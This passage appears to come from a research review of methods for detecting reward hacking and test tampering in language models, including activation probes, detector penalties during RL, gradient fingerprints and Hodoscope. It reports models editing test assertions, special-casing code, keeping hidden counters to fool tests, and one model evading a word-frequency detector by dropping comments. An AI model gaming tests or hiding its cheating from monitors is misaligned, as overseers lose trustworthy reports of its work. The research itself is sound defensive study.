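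The results support treating failed attempts as examples of tampering, as Redwood's evidence probe does. But the attempt labels also included successful shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained only on failed attempts would find successful ones, as the evidence probe must.

Their most accurate practical detector combines activations recorded while the model writes with simple features of the final files. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 over both versions of the task and added about 8 milliseconds per attempt. One source of evidence may not be enough. Features based on the structure of the code and tests scored 0.988 when the model could edit the tests, since most cheating then left a visible change in the test file, but 0.500 (chance level) when it could not.

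### When training leaves only successful tampering

Failed tampering attempts are most useful when a model makes many of them, but reinforcement learning rewards the model for making fewer. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 solutions involve tampering early in training, and half of those attempts fail, leaving inconsistent measurements. The developer has 50 failed attempts to learn from. If the model later tampers in 300 of every 1,000 solutions and succeeds 99% of the time, the developer has only three, even though the problem is much worse.

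Roger and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, because they wrote or generated all their tampering instead of training a model to do it. They suggest that people could produce examples of partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every measurement. Developers could also train a copy of the model with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements and collect its failed tampering attempts in a safer environment. With either method, the failed attempts would have to resemble the real model's successful tampering.

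A developer could instead use a detector early, before the failures disappear, and penalize whatever it flags. Jiang and colleagues tried this with labeled data. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracting λ times the detector's score (from 0 to 1). Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions to new problems were cheats, compared with 1–5% when λ was 2 or 10.

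A weak penalty had little effect. With λ at 0.5, a cheat that the detector is certain about still earns half a point, while an honest failure earns nothing, and about 81% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 1, a detected cheat earns the same as an honest failure. The share of passing solutions that were cheats was then about 30% after 120 training steps and reached zero in longer runs.

A low rate of detected cheating could mean that the model has learned to hide it. Two pieces of evidence suggest this mostly didn't happen here. A separate judge, GPT-5.4, decided which solutions were cheats. The fraction of attempts that were honest and passed the hidden tests also rose, from 3–6% without a penalty to 16–17% with a strong one.

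The model did evade a weaker detector, which used only word frequencies in the files. Over 240 training steps, that detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code, and the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. The activation-based detector, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of them. These experiments lasted at most 360 steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the activation-based detector.

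### Searching unlabeled runs

Other recent methods search unlabeled runs for reward hacking, the broader term for earning a high score without doing the intended task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes a "fingerprint" for each response from its gradient, which describes how training on that response would change the model. A standard clustering method divides the fingerprints into two groups, and an expert looks at samples from them to decide which group contains the cheating responses. The method then scores each response by its estimated degree of membership in that group.

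As in semi-verified learning, an expert can tell which group is honest by checking a few examples, so honest responses don't have to be the majority. However, the clearest division in the data has to be between honest and dishonest responses. If the data split into easy and hard problems instead, the expert would find honest and dishonest responses in both groups.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) looks for two clusters among a model's responses to a single prompt, so that differences between problems don't affect the result. It studies models trained on human preferences that give two kinds of response, one of them biased, when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The reward model, which scores responses during training, scores the biased kind higher. A statistical test for more than one peak gave p < 0.01 on 50 prompts for the tampering model and on two for an ordinary model.

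That is good evidence that something is wrong with the model, but the method was much worse at identifying the prompts responsible, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a false alarm rate of 56%.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares two sets of runs to find actions more common in one of them. It compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary software tasks with about 26,000 on the impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench. Several separate groups of actions occurred only on the impossible tasks, including editing test assertions, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden counters to fool the tests. The original ImpossibleBench study had found the same behavior by reading whole runs.

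The result is useful for an investigator who doesn't know what kind of cheating to look for. But ImpossibleBench is an unusually favorable test, since every passing solution cheats. Honest agents may also respond to a test that contradicts the instructions in ways that would stand out, such as rerunning the test or reporting the problem, so a person still has to decide what each group of actions means.

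Simply asking a language model to find the cheating can fail badly. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's run and the reported result for runs from 26 tasks. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the cheating runs and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate ones. The accuracy of such judges also seems to depend on the kind of cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models have more trouble detecting shortcuts that depend on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code.

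*BenchShield* attributes the failure to missing evidence. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected its score. Finding that out may require the grader's source code, a record of how it produced the result, and the environment's configuration. Developers who want to search their runs for tampering later would need to save these along with the transcripts.
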